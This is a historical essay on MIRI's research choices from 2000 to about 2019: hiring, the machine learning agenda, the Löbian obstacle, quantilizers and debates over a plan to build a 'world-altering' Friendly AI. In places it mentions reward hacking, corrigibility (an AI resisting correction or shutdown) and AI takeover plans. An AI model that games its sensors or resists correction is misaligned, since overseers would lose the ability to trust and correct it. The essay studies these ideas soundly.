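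A machine learning researcher could have started on the tank problem by training image classifiers and counting how often they asked for help. MIRI instead emphasised finding realistic statistical bounds on a system's errors and questions before anyone used it, and said that much of the programme would aim at better theoretical understanding. But it expected the work to be easier to share with machine learning researchers than its work on logic had been.

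Taylor and her colleagues had clearly read some of the literature. They discussed generative adversarial models, in which one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. They pointed out that the first network is rewarded only for copying features the second can detect, so it might learn to write stories that are secretly plagiarised. This was a good observation about a technique that was then two years old, but a careful reader could make it without having trained such a model.

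*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out the full agenda that summer. All four authors worked at MIRI. *Concrete Problems* appeared at about the same time, and the two groups had been in touch, since Taylor thanked Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt for discussion. Some of the problems were nearly the same. MIRI wanted a system that would put a real strawberry in the room rather than trick its own sensors into perceiving one, and tricking the sensors is a case of what *Concrete Problems* called reward hacking. By 2016, MIRI's researchers and experimenters at Google could agree on what a problem was and still approach it differently, and MIRI's older picture of the idealized agent can't fully explain that difference.

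In August 2016, MIRI named five people to work on its new machine learning agenda, including Stuart Armstrong of FHI, and six to work on agent foundations (MIRI 2016). Soares expected modest progress on the machine learning agenda. By November, MIRI had run a second machine learning workshop (MIRI 2016).

The results fell short of MIRI's own predictions. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) scored the past year's progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Work on logical uncertainty and related problems got a 5. Most of the new agenda came under error tolerance, which got a 1, and value specification, which got a 2. MIRI had predicted a 3 for both. Both areas had scored 1 in 2015, so MIRI had been making little progress on them before the new agenda existed.

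The agenda did not last much longer. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) described it as "less obviously tractable" than MIRI's other work, and said the researchers working on it had moved on to other projects on good terms. Their departure was the main reason MIRI spent less than planned that year. An outside review for donors, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, found that MIRI's publications had changed less than its 2016 announcement had suggested, and that most still concerned agent foundations. This relieved the reviewer, who had thought the move towards machine learning was a mistake because few people elsewhere would do MIRI's older kind of work.

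A shortage of experimenters may have contributed to this failure. People who could run experiments might have found small, measurable pieces of the problems to work on. But the problems were hard, and the team was small and had less than two years. MIRI judged the agenda less tractable, but we can't tell from that whether somebody else would have found it more tractable.

### Looking for engineers

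Senior staff at MIRI had meanwhile come to think that human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had expected and was more likely to resemble existing machine learning. One reason was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the best human Go players without any great conceptual advance. At the end of April 2017, MIRI advertised for software engineers to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning.

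MIRI's *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* listed machine learning experience as "not required, though it is a plus". Applicants did need broad and deep programming skills, and had to be "highly familiar" with the basic ideas of AI alignment. Interns would start by replicating recent papers and learning the standard tools, and would test MIRI's own ideas only after doing this successfully.

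MIRI could reasonably accept less experienced candidates in order to find people who cared about its mission. Experienced machine learning engineers were expensive by 2017, and a good programmer can learn much of the work. The policy was harder on the interns, who were supposed to learn experimental machine learning at an institute where few people had practised it.

The summer's trials led to one hire. One intern, Max Harms, did practical safety work, helping to build RL-Teacher, a free tool for training AI systems with human feedback. But the method came from outside MIRI, which described the tool as based on joint research by OpenAI and DeepMind. In December MIRI shifted its attention from interns to highly skilled engineers who could start full-time.

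MIRI continued to hire mathematicians. Its research fellows that spring included Sam Eisenstat, who had studied pure mathematics and came from Google (MIRI 2017). By then it could afford to hire more mathematicians or machine learning researchers. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016, and spent just under $2.1 million. Blake Borgeson, who had led machine learning work at the biotechnology company Recursion, was also helping MIRI recruit, but he joined its board and not its research team.

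### The "living library"

MIRI also looked for one person to keep its researchers informed about machine learning. The job advertisement, *ML Living Library Opening*, is undated, but the numbering of MIRI's posts places it between the end of April 2017 and the start of September 2018. It mentions rapid progress on the video game Dota 2, where an OpenAI program first beat a leading professional in August 2017, so MIRI probably published it after that. By January 2021 MIRI was no longer taking applications, but it didn't say whether it had filled the job.

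The job was for "a very specialized autodidact" who would read every interesting paper on machine learning, past and present, and tell the others what mattered. This person would answer colleagues' questions about techniques and the history of the field, and volunteer information, because researchers who hadn't read the same papers often wouldn't know what to ask. They would also help engineers find out why their code wasn't working.

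MIRI's example of such help was telling an engineer, "Oh, you forgot the pooling layer in your convolutional neural network." Convolutional networks are a standard design for recognising images, and a pooling layer shrinks the image by summarising small patches of it. Students meet both in an introductory course. The example is poor evidence that MIRI's engineers made beginners' mistakes, because it comes from an advertisement that needed examples applicants would recognise and that has a joking tone throughout.

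The duties are better evidence, since they imply that MIRI had engineers writing neural network code by about 2018 and that its researchers weren't keeping up with the literature as closely as they wanted. In a machine learning laboratory, this knowledge is spread among many people, who each read the papers their own projects depend on. MIRI wanted to get much of it from one employee. It was willing to train that employee, since it offered to pay the right person "to become an expert" and would consider people who needed three months of preparation.

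MIRI's advertisement for a living library doesn't show that nobody there knew machine learning. MIRI wrote, correctly, that keeping up with the field was a challenge for any group, and a laboratory full of specialists might want a living library too. The advertisement is even less informative about 2013, when MIRI had no engineers to help. If anything, it suggests that MIRI had begun to take machine learning seriously.

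### Retraining grants and workshops for computer scientists

Buck Shlegeris, the contact for the living library post, also ran two efforts to bring in people with technical skills. The first began in 2018, when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to support programmers and other technical people who were considering moving into AI safety. The money would let them leave their jobs and study full-time. Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI expected this to take each person three to six months. MIRI took no formal applications and had made two grants by September (MIRI, 2018).

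Shlegeris met the first three grant recipients through his recruiting for MIRI. He wanted people who were already mostly sure they would work on safety, rather than machine learning enthusiasts who might take an interest in it. Two soon finished, and both had replicated several papers in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. One found a job in AI safety, and the other went into data science while hoping to move to safety later. By the following year, Shlegeris was describing them as three-month grants.

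Replicating several papers in a few months is a substantial achievement, and it counts against the idea that people without the right degree were shut out of experiments. But Shlegeris had chosen the recipients carefully, and they were learning in 2018, when they could use published code and explanations. The grants also didn't make them experienced researchers, because they were reproducing results already shown to be possible and hadn't yet had to decide what to try.

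The second effort was a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which MIRI ran with CFAR. According to Timelines Wiki, the first took place in February 2018, and there were seven more that year and many more in 2019. Each lasted five days and combined AI safety with CFAR's rationality training. Shlegeris handled admissions, taught classes and led discussions about AI risk. He said the name was slightly misleading, because the workshops also accepted technical people from other fields.

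Participants in these workshops already had technical skills and learned why they might use them on AI safety, whereas the retraining grants worked the other way around.

### What MIRI knew by 2019

MIRI's machine learning expertise in 2019 is hard to quantify because MIRI named many of its recruits without saying which of them had trained learning systems professionally. Two new recruits, Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun, had joined the staff by September 2018, and Shlegeris was splitting his time between recruitment and technical work that involved both mathematics and programming.

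MIRI's publications from 2017 on don't show how much machine learning its researchers knew. Early that year it began keeping more of its results private, because it feared that some of its new research might speed up the development of advanced AI. A skilled experimenter could have worked there for years without producing a peer-reviewed paper. MIRI certainly had more people who could program a neural network in 2019 than in 2013, but outsiders can't tell how good they were at research.

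### Machine learning students who worried about AI

Around 2013, machine learning researchers outside MIRI rarely worked on AI safety, and few seem to have thought about it. Shane Legg at DeepMind was an important exception. FHI's work on AI was mostly philosophical. Few LessWrong readers worked in AI, and most of those who did were probably not doing safety research.

David Krueger's memoir *Diary of a Doomer* (2026) describes what it was like to be a student with these worries. In late 2012 Krueger was considering giving up on a music career and applying to graduate school in one of half a dozen subjects. He watched an online course on neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had just won the leading competition in image recognition. Krueger had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He now thought it might take a couple of decades, and decided to join a research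 group in the field.

Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, in what he considers the best group in the world for the subject at the time. He expected that its researchers would have good reasons not to worry about human extinction, would look forward to AI replacing humanity, or wouldn't have thought about it. Most hadn't thought about it. When a fellow student asked over drinks what would happen after AI surpassed people, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were mad.

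Krueger believes he was the second person to enter AI mainly because of the risk of extinction, after Owain Evans. He used to think he was the first, and Legg may also have entered for that reason. Krueger knew one laboratory well and gives no count of students.

Some students who shared Krueger's worries may also have hidden them from him. He testified to Canada's parliament that the risk of extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it. Still, there were probably not many such students in 2013, and MIRI probably could not have found them easily.

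Krueger's own start counts somewhat against the supply explanation. His undergraduate college had no computer science department, and he was still learning basic programming when he began his master's degree. He was surprised that Montreal admitted him. Neural networks were a fringe subject with only a handful of research groups, so an outsider who noticed their promise early could still get in. Some of the gifted young mathematicians MIRI was trying to recruit in 2013 could presumably have done the same, but MIRI encouraged them to study logic instead.

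### Where trained researchers came in

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) got people at Montreal talking about the subject, though the conversation was not friendly at first. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors and now a prominent advocate of work on these risks, said at the time that people were reading too much science fiction. He sent the research group an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The discussion that followed had 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

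FLI had organised the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, with MIRI as co-organiser according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The research priorities linked to the letter included some of MIRI's concerns. One was corrigibility, the problem of designing a system that won't resist being corrected or switched off, and the document called for both theoretical and practical work on it. Elon Musk gave $10 million, and FLI invited researchers to apply for grants.

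In June 2015, Soares knew of nobody outside MIRI who was working towards a theory of highly reliable advanced agents. But he wrote that "lots of people" would be doing other kinds of long-term safety research once these grants came through. With the grants, a machine learning researcher could be paid to work on safety without moving to Berkeley, learning provability logic or joining a community of rationalists.

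Unlike MIRI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, CHAI, could offer a doctorate under an established professor of AI. Russell had co-written what Krueger calls the most popular AI textbook before deep learning, so he brought academic standing more than experience with the newest neural networks. CHAI and MIRI soon drew on some of the same young people. MIRI (2017) announced that both were looking for summer interns, and in August 2018 their interns held a weekend workshop together. CHAI (2018) listed five participants from its own programme, seven from MIRI and one from neither.

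Companies had the most experience training large systems. OpenAI and DeepMind jointly developed the method behind RL-Teacher, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns from their choices. MIRI could get some of this expertise by collaborating with them. Jan Leike of DeepMind became one of MIRI's research advisers in early 2017, and MIRI was working on a project with DeepMind that spring. MIRI had also cut back on general outreach to AI researchers after *Concrete Problems* appeared, to build closer ties with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

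The database AI Watch gives a rough idea of the state of the field by about 2019. It credits six people, including Leike, Legg and Krueger, with DeepMind's plan for recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI systems they have already trained to help evaluate the next ones. It lists the four authors from 2016 for MIRI's machine learning agenda. These lists cover only authors, so they leave out anyone who ran experiments without writing an agenda. By then machine learning engineers also had a recognised way into the field. In late 2018, MIRI recommended a podcast to its readers in which Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler explained how to move from machine learning engineering into AI safety.

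## Did the research programme choose the people?

If the recruits' training led the community to theory, the recruits should have come before the theory. MIRI is the best case for checking this, because its plans go back to its founding, when it had no mathematicians and meant to write a program.

### The plan to write a self-improving AI

In the year he co-founded the institute, Yudkowsky was planning a software project. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) he proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than people but could redesign itself, then use its greater intelligence to redesign itself again, until it surpassed them. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls self-improving software a dream of computer scientists since their field began. Yudkowsky wanted to finish the project by 2010, and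 preferably by 2005, because he feared that weapons made with nanotechnology would destroy humanity first.

He expected the project to need a great deal of "original, brilliant coding", and thought earlier researchers had been wrong to hope that a few simple principles would be enough. Volunteers would write the core of the system as open-source software, and he planned a new programming language called Flare. Early versions of the AI would help programmers find bugs, which would give companies a commercial reason to develop it further. The institute would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people, including some publicists and a few researchers.

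After the institute was founded, Yudkowsky gave up the open-source plan in favour of a private team, because he thought he might have found a way to build a seed AI with fewer resources. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, about the design features and cognitive architecture that would make such an AI benevolent. The institute launched Flare, a programming language, the next month and shelved it within a year. According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article about the institute, the institute's analysts had decided that inventing a new language reflected "an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". This is weak evidence of the institute's reasons, because the article's editors are unknown. If it is right, the institute was already putting theory first in 2002, about two years before it hired its second full-time employee.

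The institute still kept looking for programmers. In June 2004 it published a job description called "Becoming a Seed AI Programmer" and announced its second researcher, the British software engineer Michael Wilson. In 2005 it still expected to write the AI in C++ or Java, two ordinary programming languages, once full-scale work began. The supply explanation fits this period poorly, because the institute was moving towards theory even though it wanted programmers and had found one.

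### From code to theory

By MIRI's later account, it turned to making AI safe in about 2003. It had first hoped to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Without that assumption, a seed AI was dangerous unless its designers knew in advance what goals it would have after rewriting itself many times.

Much of MIRI's theory dates from the next few years. MIRI reports that from 2003 to 2009 Yudkowsky worked on how to design a Friendly AI that chooses actions by their consequences. Marcello Herreshoff joined him for some of this work, as did Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay in the summer of 2006. They found early versions of many of the problems that MIRI offered to mathematicians in 2013. Yudkowsky's decision theory dates from about 2005, though he didn't write it up in much detail until 2009 and 2010.

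In the 2009 forum discussion about recruiting from Google, Yudkowsky explained why he wasn't programming. His critic had pointed out that rival projects had designs and running code. "Step One is knowing which code to write," Yudkowsky answered, and he said it was futile to start the next step before finishing the first. Plenty of people had rushed ahead, he said, and had learned only that they didn't know what to write. He said he already knew that he couldn't write a Friendly AI yet, and didn't need five years of programming to find out. A forum member who had built AI for narrow tasks sympathised, saying it had taken a few years to realise that the whole subfield was worthless.

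This is a good argument against trying to build a complete AI without a design, but a much weaker one against experiments, because a small experiment is one way to learn which code to write. Yudkowsky seems to have thought of programming as the last stage of the project, when a team would carry out a finished design, and hardly at all as a way to find out how learning systems behave. Someone who thinks this way will put off programming until the theory is done, whatever they studied.

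### The agenda before the mathematicians

The institute's work and its recruiting changed at different times:

| Period | Main work | People it looked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | Designs for a seed AI, the Flare language | Programmers |
| 2003–2005 | Theory of Friendly AI | Programmers for an eventual development team |
| 2006–2012 | Mostly outreach, with some theory that stayed largely unpublished | Writers and organisers, then increasingly people with exceptional mathematical talent |
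| 2013–2014 | Mathematics of Friendly AI | Mathematicians |

Theoretical work was under way for years before the institute made a serious effort to find mathematicians. Even in December 2009, when it hoped for olympiad-level talent, its *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* listed jobs such as planning a popular book, improving the LessWrong wiki and making videos about AI risk. Fellows could also write academic papers on subjects like the economics of AI software, and theoretical computer science would help with many of these papers, according to the call. None of the listed work required new mathematics.

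When the institute sought mathematicians, its leaders said the problem required them. Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 recruiting plan called for olympiad-level ability because a Friendly AI team would have to create a lot of new mathematics. The LessWrong post *So You Want to Save the World* similarly argues that the world needs mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers because certain technical problems must be solved before anyone builds a superintelligence. In an online question-and-answer session, Muehlhauser called the institute "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group", reasoning that AIs are made of mathematics. The institute still had few technical results, so he was describing what he wanted it to become.

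One reader of the 2012 plan objected that "new math" could mean two things. If it included algorithms, the reader said, most AI programmers were already mathematicians. If it meant what academic mathematicians do, the reader saw little connection with building AI. Muehlhauser needed something close to the academic meaning to conclude that the problem called for olympiad medallists, and he didn't argue for it at any length.

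People often give reasons for a choice after they have made it, so the dates of the work are better evidence than these arguments. The dates have a weakness too, because they come mostly from MIRI's own review of 2013 and much of the early work was unpublished. But a commenter in an earlier forum thread, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, gave a similar account, saying that the work on Friendly AI had come disproportionately from Yudkowsky and, to a lesser extent, Herreshoff. The commenter added that Yudkowsky had spent the past several years on his blogs and a book partly to recruit a larger team for that work.

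If that is right, LessWrong was partly a way to find people for a research programme that already existed. A supporter of the supply explanation can still reply that two or three early collaborators who liked mathematics could have made the programme more mathematical while it was small. The records are too thin to rule this out.

### What MIRI could buy in 2013

The best evidence for supply comes from MIRI's strategy of April 2013, which followed dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders. MIRI divided its past research into three kinds: expository research, which explained existing ideas about AI risk; strategic research, on how the technology might develop and what people could do about it; and Friendly AI research, on how to build a safe system. Friendly AI research consisted of "math problems", which could be stated precisely, and "philosophy problems", which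 were so confusing that nobody knew how to state them. One philosophy problem was how to work out what people would want if they knew more.

MIRI chose to do mathematical research. It said that good strategic research was "difficult to purchase" because few people had the knowledge and ability to do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because much of the existing analysis had never been written down clearly. It thought good philosophical research was just as hard to purchase. By contrast, a mathematician with the right background could grasp a well-stated problem quickly and enjoy working on it without caring about AI risk. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. MIRI also saw Yudkowsky's lead in the technical theory as an advantage.

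These are supply arguments, but they are mainly about people MIRI hoped to attract. Its staff had experience in exposition, strategy and outreach. Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, was going to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy, and Yudkowsky had just spent most of three months on it. If MIRI had done what its people were used to, it would probably have continued with that work. It hadn't decided to hire mathematicians. Money was short, and workshops at about $5,000 each were a cheaper way to find out how to produce the research.

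More importantly, MIRI's reasons favour mathematics over philosophy and strategy, but not over experiments, which weren't among the options it was comparing. Those reasons could have supported experiments too, since a doctoral student in machine learning can also take up a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries, and can publish the results. Of these reasons, only Yudkowsky's lead would have counted against experiments. MIRI had already decided to do theory, and the availability of mathematicians helped determine which kind.

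Within a year, the hope that mathematicians could contribute without caring about Friendly AI looked too optimistic. MIRI found that the people who made the most new progress were thinking explicitly about Friendly AI, while others could spend all day on closely related mathematics and produce nothing useful. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser added that newcomers had trouble contributing at workshops and needed better tutorials and more time to think.

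MIRI responded by trying to recruit and train people for its existing agenda. It planned workshops mainly for veterans, tutorials in many cities, a published overview of its research problems, and a book version of the Sequences. It also considered advertising in a magazine for mathematicians and another for computer scientists. Its leaders saw no reason to change the research, because the earlier workshops had convinced them that it was highly tractable. The mathematicians therefore influenced the agenda in one way, since MIRI might have given it up if they had made no progress in 2013.

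Another passage in the 2014 plan gives a better test of whether the agenda or the people came first. MIRI had heard that AI researchers, prompted partly by Stuart Russell's conversations at conferences, were starting to ask what they and their students could do about the problem. These researchers had different skills from the workshop participants, so if MIRI had been fitting its agenda to the available talent, it should have shifted the agenda towards those skills. Instead, MIRI took their interest as a reason to finish the technical agenda it was already developing. MIRI also had unusual power over what recruits worked on because, by its own account, it was the only place offering full-time jobs in Friendly AI research.

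### How an agent can trust its successor

MIRI's standard example of a well-stated problem was how a self-modifying AI can trust the next version of itself. The framing explanation should fit this example well, because the problem is about an idealized agent.

Suppose an AI is about to write a more capable successor. It can't predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would hardly need the successor. It can only check the rule by which the successor will choose. In the simplest version, the first AI acts only when it can prove that an action will achieve its goal, G, and the successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms. The first AI then knows that the successor will take an action b only if there is a proof that b leads to G. To approve the successor, it must be able to conclude that b really does lead to G:

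□(b → G) → (b → G)

This has the form □P → P, so by Löb's theorem the first AI can prove it only if it can already prove that b leads to G. The first AI can therefore trust the successor's decision only after checking it, but it built the successor to avoid that work. MIRI called this the "Löbian obstacle".

One way round this problem is to give the first AI an extra axiom, that whatever the successor's axioms prove is true. The first AI can then approve the successor, but the successor lacks the extra axiom, so it can only approve something with weaker axioms than its own. If the first AI starts with five levels of these extra axioms, it can begin a chain of five successors, but the fifth can't approve another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's early work led to a method called the "infinite waterfall", which uses an endless descending series of axiom systems so the chain never has to end.

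Some of this comes directly from picturing the AI as an idealized agent, which has a definite goal, separate from its beliefs, and wants its successors to keep that goal. In the October 2013 discussion that Open Philanthropy transcribed, Yudkowsky explained why he worried more about goals than beliefs. If a fault gives an AI false beliefs, its predictions fail, and the working parts of the system can detect the fault. If a fault changes a tenth of its utility function, nothing in the world contradicts the new goal. He expected about 10% of the work on Friendly AI to be specifying how the machine should arrive at its values, and 90% to be getting the rest of the system right so that those values survived self-improvement.

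The demand for proof doesn't come from that picture. An agent that maximizes expected utility weighs probabilities, so it would happily switch on a successor that was 99.9% likely to share its goal if the benefits were large enough. Yudkowsky had a separate argument for something like proof, which was that errors accumulate. If each rewrite independently has a probability p of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survives n rewrites is:

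(1 − p)ⁿ

If each rewrite carries a 0.1% risk of losing the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. He therefore wanted the part of the system that controlled rewriting to be as reliable as a theorem.

Jacob Steinhardt questioned whether an intelligent system needs such a part. He said that no small core of the brain makes its decisions, and that the rest carries on if a piece is removed. Yudkowsky answered that people can't edit their own code. The argument from accumulating errors depends on who is right, because a system with many overlapping checks might repair a bad rewrite before the next one.

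Yudkowsky didn't think the logic in MIRI's example was adequate for a real AI. He said first-order logic, the usual language for such proofs, was a poor fit for the outside world. He hoped to prove things about how the AI reasons, while leaving its reasoning about the world probabilistic. Muehlhauser called the wider problem that includes the Löbian obstacle a toy problem. MIRI worked on a version with strict proofs because it could state that version exactly. The idealized agent also raises the question of which values a machine should have, but MIRI put that question aside in 2013 because nobody could state it clearly. MIRI therefore drew its questions from its picture of an idealized agent, and worked first on those where it hoped to prove something.

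This kind of question could also interest people with experimental training in machine learning. Muehlhauser traced earlier work on stable self-improvement to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, whose "Gödel machine" of 2003 rewrites itself only after proving that the change will serve its goal. Schmidhuber also ran a laboratory that trained neural networks, so an interest in provable self-improvement doesn't necessarily lead people to neglect experiments.

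MIRI's leaders didn't expect advanced AI to look like an idealized agent by default. In the same discussion, Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but he thought a safe system would need a different design from the beginning. Yudkowsky was willing to put a statistical vision system inside a Friendly AI, provided it didn't control decisions or rewriting. The idealized agent described what they wanted to build more than what they expected AI to become. This makes the framing explanation more plausible, because people who mean to build a different kind of machine have less to learn from experiments on existing ones.

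### The founder's education

Yudkowsky never attended college, and he had no formal training in mathematics that might have pushed him towards theory. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes him as an autodidact. He could program, at least well enough to write the Python script that produced the web pages of his 2000 plan. In 2000 he wanted to start writing the code, and in 2009 he said that nobody knew which code to write. He had no degree at either time, so his formal education can't explain the change, although he may have taught himself a good deal of mathematics in between.

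The people around him don't seem to have been established mathematicians either. A reader of *Building toward a Friendly AI team* complained that none of the institute's core members had any interesting accomplishments in mathematics, and suspected that their talk of elite mathematicians was meant to make them look clever. The complaint was hostile, and Paul Christiano would be an obvious exception if it were extended beyond the core members. But if it was roughly fair, the leaders chose mathematics because they thought the work needed it, not because they were good at it, and they looked for mathematicians who had the skills they lacked.

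Teaching himself may have affected Yudkowsky's choices in other ways, since logic is easier to learn alone than experimental work. He also kept his distance from universities. In 2009 he said the academic rule of counting only published work was just a status game, and that he lost little by dealing only with academics willing to discuss a blog post. This distance left him free to spend years on problems no department would have recognised, and probably meant he met fewer people who trained learning systems.

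Yudkowsky's influence on the others is easier to document, because he largely defined what counted as progress. In the 2013 review, Muehlhauser used "Friendly AI research" to mean, with one exception, "what Yudkowsky thinks of as Friendly AI research". In 2014, MIRI noticed that its most productive contributors had read and been influenced by the Sequences, and inferred that the essays helped people do the research. The essays may have helped, but people who had absorbed Yudkowsky's way of thinking were also more likely to produce work that he and his colleagues would recognise as progress.

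On either reading, mathematical training wasn't enough. The mathematicians who contributed most at MIRI had also absorbed Yudkowsky's ideas, which suggests that those ideas shaped the subject of the research more than the recruits' skills did.

### Wei Dai's recollection

Wei Dai did much of the early work on decision theory on LessWrong without joining MIRI. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he argues that MIRI's plan in about 2013 was to build a "world-altering" Friendly AI, and that people had good reasons to reject the plan even then. A small team would have relied on its own controversial moral philosophy, and could never have been confident that it had found every hidden problem. Success would have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have trusted them with. The plan also encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the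 race. Dai had been making a similar case since 2004, when he suggested that the institute put more effort into publicising the dangers and studying how to enhance human intelligence.

If Dai is right about the plan, MIRI's theory was design work for an AI that MIRI or a close ally would build. Doing the theory first would then have been a strategic choice, because a team that expects a single mistake to be fatal has good reason to finish the design before writing the program.

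Others remember the plan differently. One commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, recalled that the aims were always to make technical progress, create a public research field, and improve the judgement of people who would make important decisions. Another linked to texts from 2001 as proof that Yudkowsky had intended to build the AI from the start. These recollections may describe different periods, since the first commenter's decade, if it ran up to Dai's 2025 post, began in about 2015. A third commenter thought that MIRI had deliberately switched to a more limited kind of AI in about 2016.

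Dai first wrote that the plan was to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world", but changed the phrase to "world-altering" after two readers discussed it with him. He remarked that it now took hard-to-find evidence to establish something everyone on LessWrong had known twelve years earlier.

Documents from the time support him more on Yudkowsky than on MIRI as a whole. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky summed up the mission as "just go do it". He had little hope of handing safety results to another AI project decades later. But he said the work didn't have to happen "in MIRI's basement", as long as the project took the danger far more seriously than existing ones did. Muehlhauser was less committed, writing in 2012 that it wasn't obvious that the institute should host a Friendly AI team, and that building towards one would be useful either way. MIRI's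 bylaws, which he and Yudkowsky revised as a compromise in early 2013, provided for building such an AI only "as necessary".

Dai also remembers the debate as a little more one-sided than the record suggests. He asks why more people didn't argue against the plan, and says that its critics' arguments never became part of LessWrong's consensus. But in 2013 he posted *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* on the forum, arguing from philosophy's poor track record that a Friendly AI team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to so many philosophical problems. In 2025, one commenter reread some of the old discussions and became more convinced that people had seriously debated the strategy at the time.

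Dai wanted more publicity, more caution about philosophy, and research on human intelligence. None of his objections was that MIRI should have run experiments. If MIRI had taken his advice, it would have hired different people and done less mathematics, but probably no more machine learning.

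## What researchers with different training went on to do

MIRI's plans show what its leaders wanted, but we can also test the three explanations against what individual researchers did. If training decided what people worked on, those who knew machine learning should have started with experiments, and mathematicians should have kept proving theorems after experiments became easy. The evidence is limited because researchers were not randomly assigned their training, and the best-documented careers mostly belong to people who stayed in the field and did well.

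### Eleven researchers and two agendas

In August 2016 MIRI had two research agendas and named the people who would work on each. Comparing them is a useful test because they had accepted roughly the same arguments about AI and worked for, or closely with, MIRI. The table covers everyone on the list except an intern and an assistant. Most details about their training come from MIRI's staff biographies and its *Final fundraiser day* (2015).

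| Researcher | Training and earlier work | Route to MIRI | Agenda in August 2016 | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught | Co-founded it | Not assigned to one | Essays and books |
| Nate Soares | Degrees in computer science and economics; Google engineer | Sequences, then a 2013 workshop | Not assigned to one | President of MIRI |
| Benja Fallenstein | Bachelor's degree in mathematics | 2013 workshops | Agent foundations | Theory at MIRI |
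| Scott Garrabrant | Doctorate in mathematics | MIRI's 2015 summer programme | Agent foundations | Theory at MIRI |
| Abram Demski | Doctoral student in computer science | 2013 workshop | Agent foundations | Theory at MIRI |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Bachelor's degree in mathematics; algorithm engineer | Research associate | Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of learning |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Bachelor's degree in mathematics; doctoral student in logic | Worked on a MIRI paper | Agent foundations | Theory at MIRI |
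| Jessica Taylor | Master's degree in computer science, with machine learning | Spare-time work with MIRI | Machine learning | Theory at MIRI, then other projects |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Doctorate in mathematics; applied machine learning at a company | 2013 workshop | Machine learning | Other projects |
| Andrew Critch | Doctorate in mathematics, on machine learning models; stock trader | Co-founded CFAR and SPARC | Machine learning | Other projects |
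| Stuart Armstrong | Doctorate in mathematics | FHI; 2010 workshop | Machine learning | Co-founded the company Aligned AI |

MIRI didn't assign Yudkowsky or Soares to one agenda, and both planned to divide their time between research and expository writing. Of the other nine researchers, Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch had studied or worked in machine learning, and all three were among the four on the machine learning agenda. If MIRI had picked those four at random from the nine, it would have had a 1 in 21 chance of including all three.

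With so few people, one judgement about who had relevant experience makes a large difference to the result. Demski's doctoral research was on cognitive architectures, which are designs for a complete thinking program. If we count that as relevant experience, three of the four people who had it were on the machine learning agenda, and assigning people at random would put at least that many there one time in six.

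Training may therefore have influenced which subjects people at MIRI took up, as the supply explanation predicts. It seems to have had less effect on their methods, because the machine learning agenda was mostly theoretical too. Taylor and colleagues wanted systems that would avoid serious harm even if their objectives didn't quite match what the designers intended. Taylor, who had studied machine learning, worked on this problem using only mathematics.

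An ordinary maximizer picks whichever action has the highest expected utility, and that action may be one its designers never imagined. Taylor proposed a "quantilizer" instead. It starts with a source of fairly safe actions, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the person, so for any kind of harm:

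expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the person

Suppose a person would cause a disaster once in 100,000 attempts. A quantilizer that chooses from the best 1% of the person's actions would cause one at most once in 1,000 attempts. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are dangerous, but it is only useful if the person's actions are safe enough to begin with. Taylor could prove the result without training anything.

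MIRI's choice of the new subject was at least partly strategic. Someone replying in the discussion of *MIRI update and fundraising case* explained that the agenda was based on a pessimistic scenario, in which little time was left and advanced AI would be hardly more principled than the deep learning of the time. MIRI's leaders changed their minds about what to prepare for, and the people with the most relevant training took on the work.

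The table has an obvious gap. Anyone who considered MIRI's problems and went to run experiments somewhere else isn't in it.

### Programmers who took up theory

Nate Soares had the sort of background that MIRI's critics wanted its recruits to have. He had programmed professionally since 2008, and MIRI's *Nate Soares* lists jobs at Google, Microsoft and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Soares (2014) wrote in *The mechanics of my recent productivity* that he had been good at mathematics at school but decided not to pursue it. He wanted to save the world, and thought this would require charisma, economics and a reliable income.

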